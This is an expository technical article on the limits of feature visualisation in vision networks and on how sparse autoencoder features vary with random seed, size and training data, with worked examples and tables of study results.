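More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes mostly white images with sparse marks, optimised until they score as very similar to a target under an image encoder. When such an image was gradually blended into a real picture of the target, the similarity often fell sharply before it recovered. If the sparse image were just a weak version of the real one, the similarity should have risen steadily.

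Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter its visualisations without changing its normal behaviour.

### Two functions with the same extremes

Better optimisation would not remove every problem. Suppose an analyst knew a unit's true maximum and minimum activations and the images that produce them. Geirhos and colleagues asked how well the analyst could then predict the unit's activation for other inputs.

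There is always one safe guess, the midpoint between the highest and lowest activation, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$. It can never be wrong by more than

$$\frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}$$

They prove that no other rule based on the extremes has a better guarantee. For any rule and any function $f$, there is another function with the same extremes for which the rule's largest error is at least half the range.

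Two functions of one variable show why:

$$A(x)=0.1x+9\max(0,\,x-0.9)$$

$$B(x)=0.9+0.1x-9\max(0,\,0.1-x)$$

Both have their minimum of 0 at $x=0$ and their maximum of 1 at $x=1$. Plotted at steps of 0.1 and rounded to the nearest whole number, they look like this, with a star where they meet:

```
1 |     B  B  B  B  B  B  B  B  B  *
  |
  |
  |
0 |  *  A  A  A  A  A  A  A  A  A
  +----------------------------------
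     0             0.5             1
```

Unit A responds only to inputs very close to the one that maximises its activation, while unit B responds to almost any input. At $x=0.5$ their activations are 0.05 and 0.95. An analyst who knows only the extremes has to make the same prediction for both units, so the prediction will be wrong by at least 0.45 for at least one of them. Sharper bends in the activation curves would bring this minimum error arbitrarily close to 0.5.

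Both functions always increase and consist of straight pieces, and a network with two hidden units can compute either one, so knowing any of these facts in advance doesn't help. Geirhos and colleagues proved the theorem for all of these types of function, and for networks trained in the standard way to minimise error on data. They also proved that the extremes are not enough to reliably answer even the easier question of whether the activation for a new input is closer to the maximum or the minimum. This second result also covers convex functions.

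| What the analyst knows about the unit | Can the extremes show which end a new activation is closer to? |
|---|---|
| It belongs to a neural network | No |
| Its activation only increases or only decreases with each input | No |
| It is convex | No |
| Its activation changes no faster than a known limit | Only if the limit is small |
| It is a straight-line function of several inputs | No |
| It is a straight-line function of one input | Yes |

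A limit on the slope helps because it rules out sudden changes. If the slope in the drawing could never exceed 1, only the straight line from 0 to 1 would fit. But image classifiers have many thousands of inputs, and analysts rarely know a useful limit on how fast a unit's activation can change.

Like the impossibility theorem for SHAP, this one describes the worst case. Typical units may be much more predictable than A and B, but only experiments can show how much more. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthetic images to suggest hypotheses rather than to confirm them, and always looking at natural examples as well.

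### How well people predict activations

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether synthetic images help people predict a unit's activations. Participants saw reference images that activated an Inception-V1 unit very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. The reference images were either synthetic images from the 2017 recipe or photographs.

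People chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% with photographs. Those without references scored about 50%, the rate expected from guessing. People were also more confident with photographs than with synthetic images and, when right, answered 3.7 seconds faster on average. Experts did no better than lay people. Units hand-picked for their clear images did not give significantly better results than randomly chosen ones.

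One argument for synthetic images is that they separate what causes a unit to activate from what merely appears alongside it. Photographs that activate a unit may all show dogs' faces, for example, even if the unit responds only to the eyes. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this argument. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit, made two copies and covered a different square in each. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. If synthetic images reveal causes, they should help participants choose correctly more often than photographs do.

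| Task | Synthetic references | Photographs as references | No references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two photographs | 82% | 92% | about 50% |
| The same, with one strongly activating reference | 65% | 73% | – |
| Choose between two covered copies | 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

Synthetic images had no clear advantage as references. People answered 60% of the questions about covered copies correctly without references, and either kind of reference added only about seven percentage points.

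Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the choice between two photographs with 767 units from nine networks and collected over 130,000 responses. Photographs were better references than synthetic images for every network. Zimmermann et al. also made the task harder for two of the networks by using photographs with slightly less extreme activations, from the 99th percentile. Accuracy with synthetic references then fell almost to chance.

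Scores of 82% don't contradict the theorem, because the task was much easier than the one the theorem covers. Participants had to choose which of two photographs activated the unit more, and the experimenters had taken the photographs from opposite ends of the unit's range. In the drawing, someone who can't tell A from B could still say that an input of 0.99 activates both units more than an input of 0.01 does. People can also assume that images with similar content produce similar activations, which is often true of real units but isn't an assumption of the theorem. The sharp drop at the 99th percentile suggests that people had learned little about the units' behaviour away from the extremes.

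Even scores on the easy task may overstate how much people understand. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of each unit's range, which carry almost no information about what activates the unit. People still scored 60.0% for one network and 53.6% for another. They could use the weakly activating references to rule out the wrong answer. The same strategy may explain some of the earlier 82%, but it can't explain the 65% people scored with a single strongly activating reference.

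Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with two tasks: clicking where a feature is active in a new photograph, and describing the feature in words. They tested features from six vision transformers and showed participants a MACO image, nine photographs and heatmaps for each feature. Because participants saw all of these together, the results don't show how much the synthetic image contributed. Confidence was a poor guide to performance, since people describing features were most confident about those of DINOv2, the network whose features people were worst at locating.

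### Matching photographs instead of maximising

Two newer methods make the images more useful to people, at least for class units. Fel and colleagues gave 174 people a version of the covered-copy task. Those who saw MACO images did significantly better than those who saw images from the 2017 method. The people who saw the 2017 images did not do significantly better than people who saw no images.

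*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the activations of real images instead of maximising a unit's activation. The method starts with reference images, either photographs of a class or image patches that strongly activate the chosen unit. It records how the activations in each channel are distributed, then adjusts the synthetic image until its activations have a similar distribution. This discourages the repeated patterns seen in older methods, because those patterns produce too many high activations. For units inside the network, the method also gives more weight to activations that contribute to the chosen unit, so that background grass is less likely to appear in the image for a bird's beak.

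They compared the methods on ResNet-50, using images for its classes:

| Method | ResNet-50 recognises the intended class | A separate model, CLIP, recognises it |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 recipe | 21% | 7% |
| MACO | 29% | 13% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 67% |
| Real photographs | – | 69% |

The low figures in the first column are surprising because both older methods try to raise the score of the intended class. Their images apparently raised the scores of other classes even more. VITAL has an advantage in this column because it imitates ResNet-50's response to real photographs. The CLIP result is more independent, and 58 people also found VITAL's images easier to match to the right class or unit.

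All of these tests measure whether an image looks like the right thing, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. The theorem doesn't apply to VITAL, which doesn't look for an extreme, but a single image still can't determine how a unit responds to other inputs. VITAL's results also depend on the reference photographs. For the pineapple class, its images for an important unit showed groups of fruit, which Görgün and colleagues interpret as overfitting to training photographs that often show such groups. If the reference patches show groups too, the synthetic image can't reveal whether the unit would respond just as strongly to a single pineapple.

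## Sparse autoencoders and how their features change with the random seed

Activation maximisation and Network Dissection describe one unit at a time, but many units respond to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) mention a neuron in Inception-V1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and they found one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. No single label or synthetic image fits such a neuron. Researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders to find directions across many units, hoping that each direction has only one meaning.

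### Why units respond to unrelated things

One likely cause is superposition. According to this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction, which can involve several units. Suppose a layer with two units represents Korean text along $(1,0)$, citations along $(0,1)$ and dialogue along $(0.71,0.71)$. Unit 1 then responds to Korean and dialogue, and unit 2 to citations and dialogue. Activations of $(2,2)$ could come from dialogue with a strength of 2.8, or from a Korean citation with a strength of 2 for each feature. If few features are active at once, dialogue is the better guess, so later layers can usually tell the three features apart.

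Training can also produce mixed units without superposition. Bricken and colleagues consider a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common kinds of input, A to D, each with a different correct next word. If the neuron comes on only for A, the network can predict A's word with certainty but must split its prediction among three words for the other inputs. Its average loss, the penalty for poor predictions, is $\tfrac34\ln3\approx0.82$. If the neuron comes on for both A and B, the network splits its prediction between two words for every input, and the loss is $\ln2\approx0.69$. Training therefore favours the neuron that mixes two unrelated kinds of input.

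### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a separate network with one hidden layer. Researchers record a layer's activations while the original network reads a large amount of text, then train the SAE to reproduce them. The original network doesn't change. For a list of activations $x$, the SAE's encoder computes

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

and its decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation of $x$:

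$$\hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{pre}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $b_{\text{pre}}$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ are offsets learned along with the weights. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one latent. Every latent has an encoder direction (its row of $W_{\text{enc}}$), which determines what activates it, and a decoder direction (its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), which it adds to the reconstruction when active. Researchers usually treat the decoder direction as the feature.

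An SAE normally has many more latents than the layer has units, which would make it easy to copy the activations. With two latents per unit, one could carry the unit's positive values and the other its negative values. The reconstruction would be perfect but no easier to understand than the original. The training loss therefore includes a penalty for active latents:

$$\mathcal L=\|x-\hat x\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1$$

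The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activations and their approximation. The L1 penalty, $\|z\|_1$, is the sum of the latents' activations, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. For the activations $(2,2)$ in the example above, the penalty is $4\lambda$ with a Korean latent and a citation latent, but only $2.8\lambda$ with a dialogue latent. Training programs keep each decoder direction at length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the activations.

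The L1 penalty also makes the latents' activations too weak. If a single latent is enough to reconstruct an input and its correct activation is $a$, the loss is $(a-z)^2+\lambda z$, which is lowest at $z=a-\lambda/2$. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoid this by limiting the number of active latents directly:

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})\big)$$

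TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, so the main loss needs only the reconstruction term. The BatchTopK variant applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more than $k$ latents and others fewer. Gao and colleagues trained a TopK SAE with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4.

### Matching the latents of two SAEs

The random seed determines an SAE's initial weights. To measure the seed's effect, researchers train two SAEs on the same activations with different seeds and compare their latents. Shuffling an SAE's latents leaves its reconstruction unchanged, so latent 7 in one SAE may correspond to latent 20,000 in the other.

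Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, pair the latents with the Hungarian algorithm. It finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total cosine similarity without trying every possible matching. Suppose SAE A and SAE B have three latents each, and their decoder directions have these cosine similarities:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
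| A1 | **0.95** | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.15 | 0.80 | **0.75** |
| A3 | 0.05 | **0.78** | 0.30 |

B2 is the closest latent to both A2 and A3, but it can be paired with only one of them. Pairing it with A2 would leave A3 with B3, for a total of $0.95+0.80+0.30=2.05$. The matching in bold has a total of $0.95+0.75+0.78=2.48$, the highest of the six possible matchings, so the algorithm returns it.

The algorithm then runs again on the encoder directions. Paulo and Belrose count a latent as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7. Suppose the encoder matching produces the same three pairs:

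| Pair | Decoder cosine | Encoder cosine | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 and B1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | Yes |
| A2 and B3 | 0.75 | 0.62 | No |
| A3 and B2 | 0.78 | 0.74 | Yes |

Two of the three latents are shared. If the encoder matching had paired A2 with B2 and A3 with B3 instead, only A1 would count as shared.

A cosine similarity of 0.7 is far above chance, but it corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so two shared latents may not represent exactly the same thing.

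### Same data, different starting weights

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the sixth layer of Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million parameters. Both SAEs received the same 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same order, and only their starting weights differed. The matched pairs of latents fell into two groups, one with high cosine similarities and one with low ones. The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, shared 30%.

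Because of this rerun variation, an analyst who published the Pythia SAE's latents as a list of the layer's features would have published a mostly different list if the SAE had been trained with another seed.

Training more SAEs reduces the number of unmatched latents, but only slowly. Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs on Pythia and compared all nine. On average, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight. If every latent had an independent 42% chance of recurring in each of the other eight, only $0.58^8\approx1.3\%$ would have remained unmatched. Some latents must therefore be much more likely to recur than others. The best-fitting curve also levelled off above zero, so a few more SAEs would probably still have left some latents unmatched. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) find that latents that don't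 recur individually still tend to lie in subspaces that do.

The share of latents that two runs have in common also depends on how the researcher trains the SAEs:

| Change | Effect on the share of latents in common |
|---|---|
| More latents | Falls |
| More active latents per input (a larger $k$) | Falls |
| Longer training | Rises |
| ReLU with an L1 penalty instead of TopK | Rises |

The activation function still affected reproducibility when Paulo and Belrose compared SAEs with similar sparsity. Choosing TopK, which Gao and colleagues recommend for its better reconstruction, therefore makes features less reproducible. The Llama SAEs also had four times as many latents, so their lower figure doesn't show that larger models have less reproducible features.

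These effects help explain an apparent conflict with *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, in which Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs of the same size trained on GPT-2 Small and found that 94% of the latents in one had a close counterpart in the other. They compared only decoder directions and allowed several latents to share a counterpart. Allowing shared counterparts probably isn't the main reason for the conflict, because dropping the one-to-one rule made almost no difference in Paulo and Belrose's data. Paulo and Belrose point instead to the smaller size of the SAEs in earlier work and the use of ReLU rather than TopK.

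Measured agreement between SAEs can also be too high because they started from the same seed. Another group had reported good matches between SAEs for neighbouring layers in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's large public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed, so those matches may depend on the shared starting point.

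### Unshared latents that people can still interpret

Paulo and Belrose tested whether the unshared latents were all noise that an analyst could discard. They had a language model describe each latent, then tested whether the description could be used to tell texts that activate the latent from texts that don't. The average score for these SAEs was 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. Latents that recurred in more SAEs scored higher on average, but many that appeared in only one SAE also scored high.

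One of the Pythia SAEs, for example, had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, with a score of 0.87. Its partner in the other SAE responded to single characters or small groups of characters inside longer words. The cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1. Paulo and Belrose chose such examples for their contrast, so the examples don't show how common these latents are.

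Heap and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that high average scores don't guarantee that an SAE has recovered features the network learned. Still, because an SAE's features change with the random seed, it is risky to draw conclusions from a missing latent. Some researchers hope that a full list of a model's features would help them verify that it will never lie. But an auditor who finds no latent for deception in one SAE might have found one in an SAE trained with another seed.

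### Similar reconstructions from different latents

Researchers usually judge whether an SAE has worked by how well it reconstructs its input. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether SAEs with similar reconstructions also have similar latents. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and used Paulo and Belrose's criterion to match each one with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. Their experiment varied the amount of training data rather than the seed.

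To measure reconstruction, they replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's approximation and recorded how well the model still predicted the next token. If $L$ is the model's normal loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ its loss with the approximation and $L_0$ its loss when zeros replace the activations, then

$$\text{loss recovered}=\frac{L_0-L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_0-L}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters:

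| Training tokens | Loss recovered | Encoder and decoder matchings agree | Shared with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.979 | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 0.985 | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 0.985 | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| 500 million | 0.987 | – | – |

The loss figures are for SAEs with about 16,000 latents and $k=80$, and SAEs with $k=160$ show the same pattern. At 5 million tokens the loss score is within 0.01 of the reference, although only one latent in 45 is shared. Between 25 and 50 million tokens the score stays the same to three decimal places, while the share of matching latents rises by 12 percentage points. The quality of written descriptions isn't a good guide to how many latents match either, since its score was 0.815 at 5 million tokens and 0.821 at 500 million.

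Other models gave similar results. With BatchTopK and 50 million tokens, 18% of latents matched the reference for Qwen3-8B and 15% for Pythia-160M. ReLU SAEs again had higher match rates, with 47% for Gemma, 30% for Qwen and 32% for Pythia.

The two matchings can agree on a pair of latents whose directions aren't similar, so the more encouraging figures in the agreement column don't by themselves show that the SAEs learned similar features. Both matchings chose one pair of ReLU latents with a moderate cosine similarity, between 0.4 and 0.6, because no better match was left. The latent from the 5-million-token SAE responded to medical topics, especially cancer, while its partner in the reference SAE responded to mathematical expressions and code.

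The agreement may also partly reflect shared starting weights. Ghosh and colleagues give latent numbers for three example pairs, and in two of them the number is the same in both SAEs. With thousands of latents, that would be very unlikely if the starting weights had been different. SAEs with different seeds might therefore match even less often. But two SAEs trained on 500 million tokens with different seeds probably wouldn't match completely either, so the 29% figure doesn't mean that a lack of data accounts for the other 71%.

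### Why good reconstruction doesn't certify individual latents

Part of the explanation is that loss recovered is an easy test. Replacing a layer's activations with zeros damages the model so badly that even a poor approximation scores well. Gao and colleagues' SAE for GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss, but with the SAE's approximation in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of the computation. The small differences in the Gemma results are also larger in relative terms. The SAE trained on 5 million tokens falls 0.021 short of a perfect score, about 60% more than the reference's 0.013.

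Very different sets of latents can reconstruct the same activations equally well, so a stricter test of reconstruction would not solve the problem. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case of an SAE that has an unlimited number of latents but uses only one at a time. If its latents cover the whole space densely enough, one of them always reproduces the input exactly. This reconstruction is as sparse as possible, but the latents contain no information about how the network organises its activations.

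Leask and colleagues give a more realistic example. Suppose a layer represents three colours and three shapes, each along its own direction. An SAE with six latents can use one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two latents. An SAE with nine latents can use one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. Both SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly. If "blue" and "square" are at right angles and each has a strength of 1, the L1 penalty is $2\lambda$ for the six-latent SAE and $1.4\lambda$ for the nine-latent one. The sparser SAE has the lower loss, although none of its latents represents "blue" alone.

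The "blue square" direction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the "blue" direction, so it would narrowly pass the 0.7 threshold for that direction, although the two latents mean different things.

Ghosh and colleagues set out conditions under which SAEs trained on different amounts of data must end up with the same latents:

1. Both SAEs minimise the same loss on the same kind of data.
2. There is enough data for the average loss in training to approach the loss on all such data.
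3. Training comes close to the lowest possible loss.
4. The features are identifiable, meaning that every solution with the lowest loss has the same encoder and decoder directions, apart from their order.

If all four conditions hold, the two sets of latents converge as the amount of data grows. A good reconstruction score is some evidence for the third condition but none for the fourth. If two different sets of latents tie for the lowest loss, more data will not break the tie. The third condition can fail even when the score is good, since training may stop at one of many solutions that are nearly as good as the best. Paulo and Belrose consider this the mathematical reason for the differences between seeds.

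Reconstruction is a property of the whole set of latents, so good reconstruction doesn't show that any one of them is reproducible. Song, Muhamed and colleagues therefore argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* that researchers should routinely report consistency between runs alongside reconstruction and sparsity.

### Latents that change with the size of the SAE

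The researcher chooses the number of latents, and there is no agreed correct value. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. To compare two sizes, they inserted latents from the larger SAE into the smaller one.

Some inserted latents improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction, so they contained information that it had missed. Leask and colleagues call these novel latents. Others made the reconstruction worse because the smaller SAE already had similar latents, so adding them counted the same information twice. The effect depended mostly on the inserted latent's cosine similarity to its nearest neighbour in the smaller SAE, and a threshold of 0.7 separated the two groups fairly well.

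By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE were novel compared with the smallest. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE had cosine similarities to it of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's reconstruction error was 22% higher on inputs that activated this latent than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's was 13% higher. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller SAE reduced its average error by almost 10%.

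Small SAEs are therefore incomplete. Larger SAEs capture some of the missing information, but they also reorganize the information that smaller ones already have. Sometimes one latent splits into several more specific ones, as when a latent for mathematics becomes separate latents for algebra and geometry. In other cases, several latents combine into one, as in the "blue square" example.

To see how often larger SAEs combine features, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a "meta-SAE", on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had only 2,304 latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. The direction for "Albert Einstein" broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, and words starting with a capital E. The parts for "Rugby" included sports, words starting with R, and Ireland.

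As a check, they gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick that latent's description out of five. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the breakdown was far from complete. Even so, these results are good evidence that many latents in a large SAE are not basic units.

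Leask and colleagues conclude that no single autoencoder size gives a unique and complete list of basic features, and recommend trying several sizes for each task. Two analysts can therefore report different features for the same layer, even with the same seed, because one wanted broad categories and the other narrow ones.

### Feature absorption

Splitting is fairly harmless if all the resulting latents are easy to recognise. Absorption is harder to notice, because a latent appears to have a simple meaning but fails to activate on some inputs that fit it. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a latent in a Gemma Scope SAE that responds to most words starting with S, but not to "short". A separate latent for "short" activates instead, and its decoder direction includes some of the "starts with S" direction. When they removed that component, the "short"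 latent no longer significantly affected the model's ability to name the word's first letter.

Sparsity encourages absorption whenever one feature always implies another. The word "short" always starts with S, so an SAE without absorption needs two active latents to represent it, one for "short" and one for "starts with S". If the "short" latent also includes the "starts with S" direction, that latent alone gives an equally good reconstruction. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this using artificial data with known features. The SAE recovered four independent features perfectly, but absorption appeared when one of them occurred only together with another.

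They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and the rate was higher in larger and sparser SAEs. Their measure counts only cases in which the main latent doesn't activate at all and a single other latent has by far the largest effect, so it probably underestimates the true rate.

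## Why sparse autoencoder features vary and how to make them more consistent

Two SAEs trained on the same activations with different seeds may learn different latents because training stopped at different imperfect solutions, or because several solutions are equally good.

### Local optima and rotated directions

Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the SAE's nonconvex loss. Such a loss can have many local optima, which are solutions that no small change to the weights improves, and the starting weights determine which one training reaches. Even so, they note that one might have expected these solutions to have more latents in common.

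A valley can also have a flat floor. Suppose a group of activations lies in a plane, and an SAE can use two latents at a time. One SAE learns the directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Another learns $(0.6,0.8)$ and $(-0.8,0.6)$, which are the same two directions rotated by 53 degrees. Both reconstruct the activations $(2,11)$ exactly:

$$(2,11)=2\,(1,0)+11\,(0,1)=10\,(0.6,0.8)+5\,(-0.8,0.6)$$

The same is true of every activation that points between $(0.6,0.8)$ and $(0,1)$. If the data contain only such activations, both SAEs have zero reconstruction loss, and more training would not favor either one. The best one-to-one matching pairs the latents at a cosine similarity of 0.6, below the usual threshold of 0.7, so the two SAEs count as sharing no latents even though their latents span the same plane.

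A TopK limit can't break this tie because both SAEs use two latents. An L1 penalty often can, since it depends on the size of the latents' activations. For the input $(2,11)$, the latents' activations add up to 13 in the first SAE and 15 in the second. Which SAE has the lower penalty overall depends on where most of the inputs lie.

### Ninety-six autoencoders on one layer

Gerasimov and colleagues measured how often each latent recurs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and $k=64$. Every SAE received the same billion tokens in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. For each latent $i$ in one SAE, they computed its reappearance probability, the share of the other 95 SAEs that had a similar latent:

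$$\hat p_i=\frac{1}{95}\sum_{s=1}^{95}\mathbf 1\left[\max_j\cos\big(e_i,e_j^{(s)}\big)\ge 0.7\right]$$

where $e_i$ is the latent's decoder direction and $e_j^{(s)}$ are the decoder directions of SAE $s$.

The average was about 0.75. About half of the latents were stable, defined as recurring in at least 95% of the other SAEs. Another 8–10% were unstable, recurring in at most 5%. The average is well above the 42% of latents that Paulo and Belrose's SAEs shared, but they used a different model, twice as many latents and a stricter criterion that also compares encoder directions.

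Gerasimov and colleagues also varied the amount of training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable features fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%. Too little training therefore does not fully explain the instability, although an SAE could remain stuck in a poor local minimum however long it trained.

Removing unstable latents changed the SAE's reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions only slightly, while removing stable ones did much more damage. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents to make the comparison fair, because these were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Unstable latents mostly responded to spelling, such as words that start with "Tor", while stable ones responded more often to phrases or topics. These results are averages, so an unstable latent could still matter for a rare behaviour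 that an auditor cares about.

The directions of the unstable latents were not random. A classifier trained to recognise them by direction in one SAE worked about as well on another. The main dimensions of the space spanned by the unstable latents in one run also approximated those in other runs well. Ghosh and colleagues cite a related finding by Lan and others that SAE features span similar spaces even in different language models.

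However, these shared spaces are large. The unstable latents were effectively spread over 59–65% of the layer's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. A random subspace with 59% of the dimensions would capture 59% of a direction's squared length on average, so the overlap is weaker evidence for rotation than it would be if the shared space had only two dimensions.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested the rotation account directly on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 general features almost perfectly, but latents for the other 20 had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25. The SAEs still recovered the plane much better than chance. This shows that crowding into a small subspace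 is enough to cause instability, but it doesn't show that crowding causes all the instability in GPT-2.

### When there is only one solution

Mathematicians have studied when data determine a unique set of directions, and Song and colleagues apply their results to SAEs. They measure agreement between two SAEs by the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC), where a dictionary is the full set of an SAE's decoder directions. For two dictionaries with $n$ directions each, $a_i$ and $a'_j$,

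$$\text{PW-MCC}=\frac1n\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|a_i\cdot a'_{\pi(i)}|}{\|a_i\|\,\|a'_{\pi(i)}\|}$$

where $\pi$ is a one-to-one matching. This is the average cosine similarity under the best matching, ignoring signs. For the earlier example of three pairs with decoder similarities of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.78, the PW-MCC is 0.83, although only two of the three latents counted as shared. A score of 0.80 therefore doesn't mean that two SAEs share 80% of their latents.

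The uniqueness result relies on the spark condition, which a dictionary satisfies at sparsity $k$ if two different combinations of at most $k$ latents never produce the same activations. Equivalently, every set of at most $2k$ directions is linearly independent, meaning that no direction in the set is a weighted sum of the others. The earlier directions for Korean text $(1,0)$, citations $(0,1)$ and dialogue $(0.71,0.71)$ satisfy the condition at $k=1$ but not at $k=2$, because $(2,2)$ could be dialogue alone or a Korean citation. The 20 features in Gerasimov and colleagues' plane also fail at $k=2$, since any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent.

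Suppose two dictionaries both satisfy the condition and reconstruct the same data exactly, with at most $k$ latents per input. The theorem then guarantees that they are identical apart from the order, length and sign of their directions, provided the data are varied enough. For a dictionary with $d$ directions, a suitable set of

$$k\binom{d}{k}^2$$

inputs is enough. With 16 directions and $k=3$, that is 940,800 inputs. With 16,384 directions and $k=20$, it is about $10^{133}$, while Song and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens. Fewer inputs may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Real SAEs also don't reconstruct activations exactly.

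Song and colleagues argue that TopK training pushes an SAE towards these conditions. They tested this on artificial eight-dimensional data with 16 true features, three of which were active at a time. They matched the SAEs to the data by giving each one 16 latents and setting the TopK SAE's $k$ to 3. With only 50,000 inputs, the TopK SAE's directions had an average similarity of 0.97 to the true features, compared with 0.63 for a standard ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty. Two unrelated sets of 16 random directions in eight dimensions would score about 0.6, so the ReLU SAE recovered very little.

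Nobody knows the true number of features in a language model. When Song and colleagues gave TopK SAEs 160 latents for 80 true features, the similarity to the true features was 0.95, but two SAEs had a PW-MCC of only 0.77 with each other. Several latents could represent the same feature well, and different runs found different versions. Disagreement between runs therefore doesn't prove that either set of latents is wrong. With 80 latents for 800 features, similarity to the true features fell to 0.75 and PW-MCC to 0.60.

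On language-model activations, TopK SAEs had a PW-MCC of 0.82 for Pythia-160M and 0.79 for Gemma-2-2B. Agreement again depended on how often a latent was active. On Pythia, average similarity between runs was 0.51 for the rarest group of latents and 0.96 for the most common. Pairs of latents with similar directions also had similar written descriptions, so the measure reflects meaning as well as geometry.

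### Why studies disagree about TopK and ReLU

Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs the most consistent of seven types on both models. Standard ReLU SAEs were the least consistent, with a PW-MCC of 0.47 on Pythia and 0.57 on Gemma. Paulo and Belrose and Gerasimov and colleagues found the opposite, but the comparisons differed in several ways:

| | Song and colleagues | Paulo and Belrose | Gerasimov and colleagues |
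|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Pythia-160M, Gemma-2-2B | GPT-2 | GPT-2 |
| Latents | 16,384 and 65,536 | mostly 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Sparsity | best-scoring setting for each type | similar for both types | similar for both types |
| Measure | average decoder similarity | share above 0.7 for encoder and decoder | share recurring in at least 95% of runs |
| More consistent | TopK | ReLU | ReLU |

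The language model is probably not the main reason, because ReLU SAEs also matched better in Ghosh and colleagues' tests of training data, which included both Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. The choice of sparsity may explain some of the difference. Song and colleagues chose the setting with the highest PW-MCC for each type, which for TopK on Pythia was $k=20$, the smallest value they tried. Gerasimov and colleagues also found TopK SAEs more stable at smaller $k$, but their ReLU SAEs were more stable still:

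| SAE type | Active latents per input | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |

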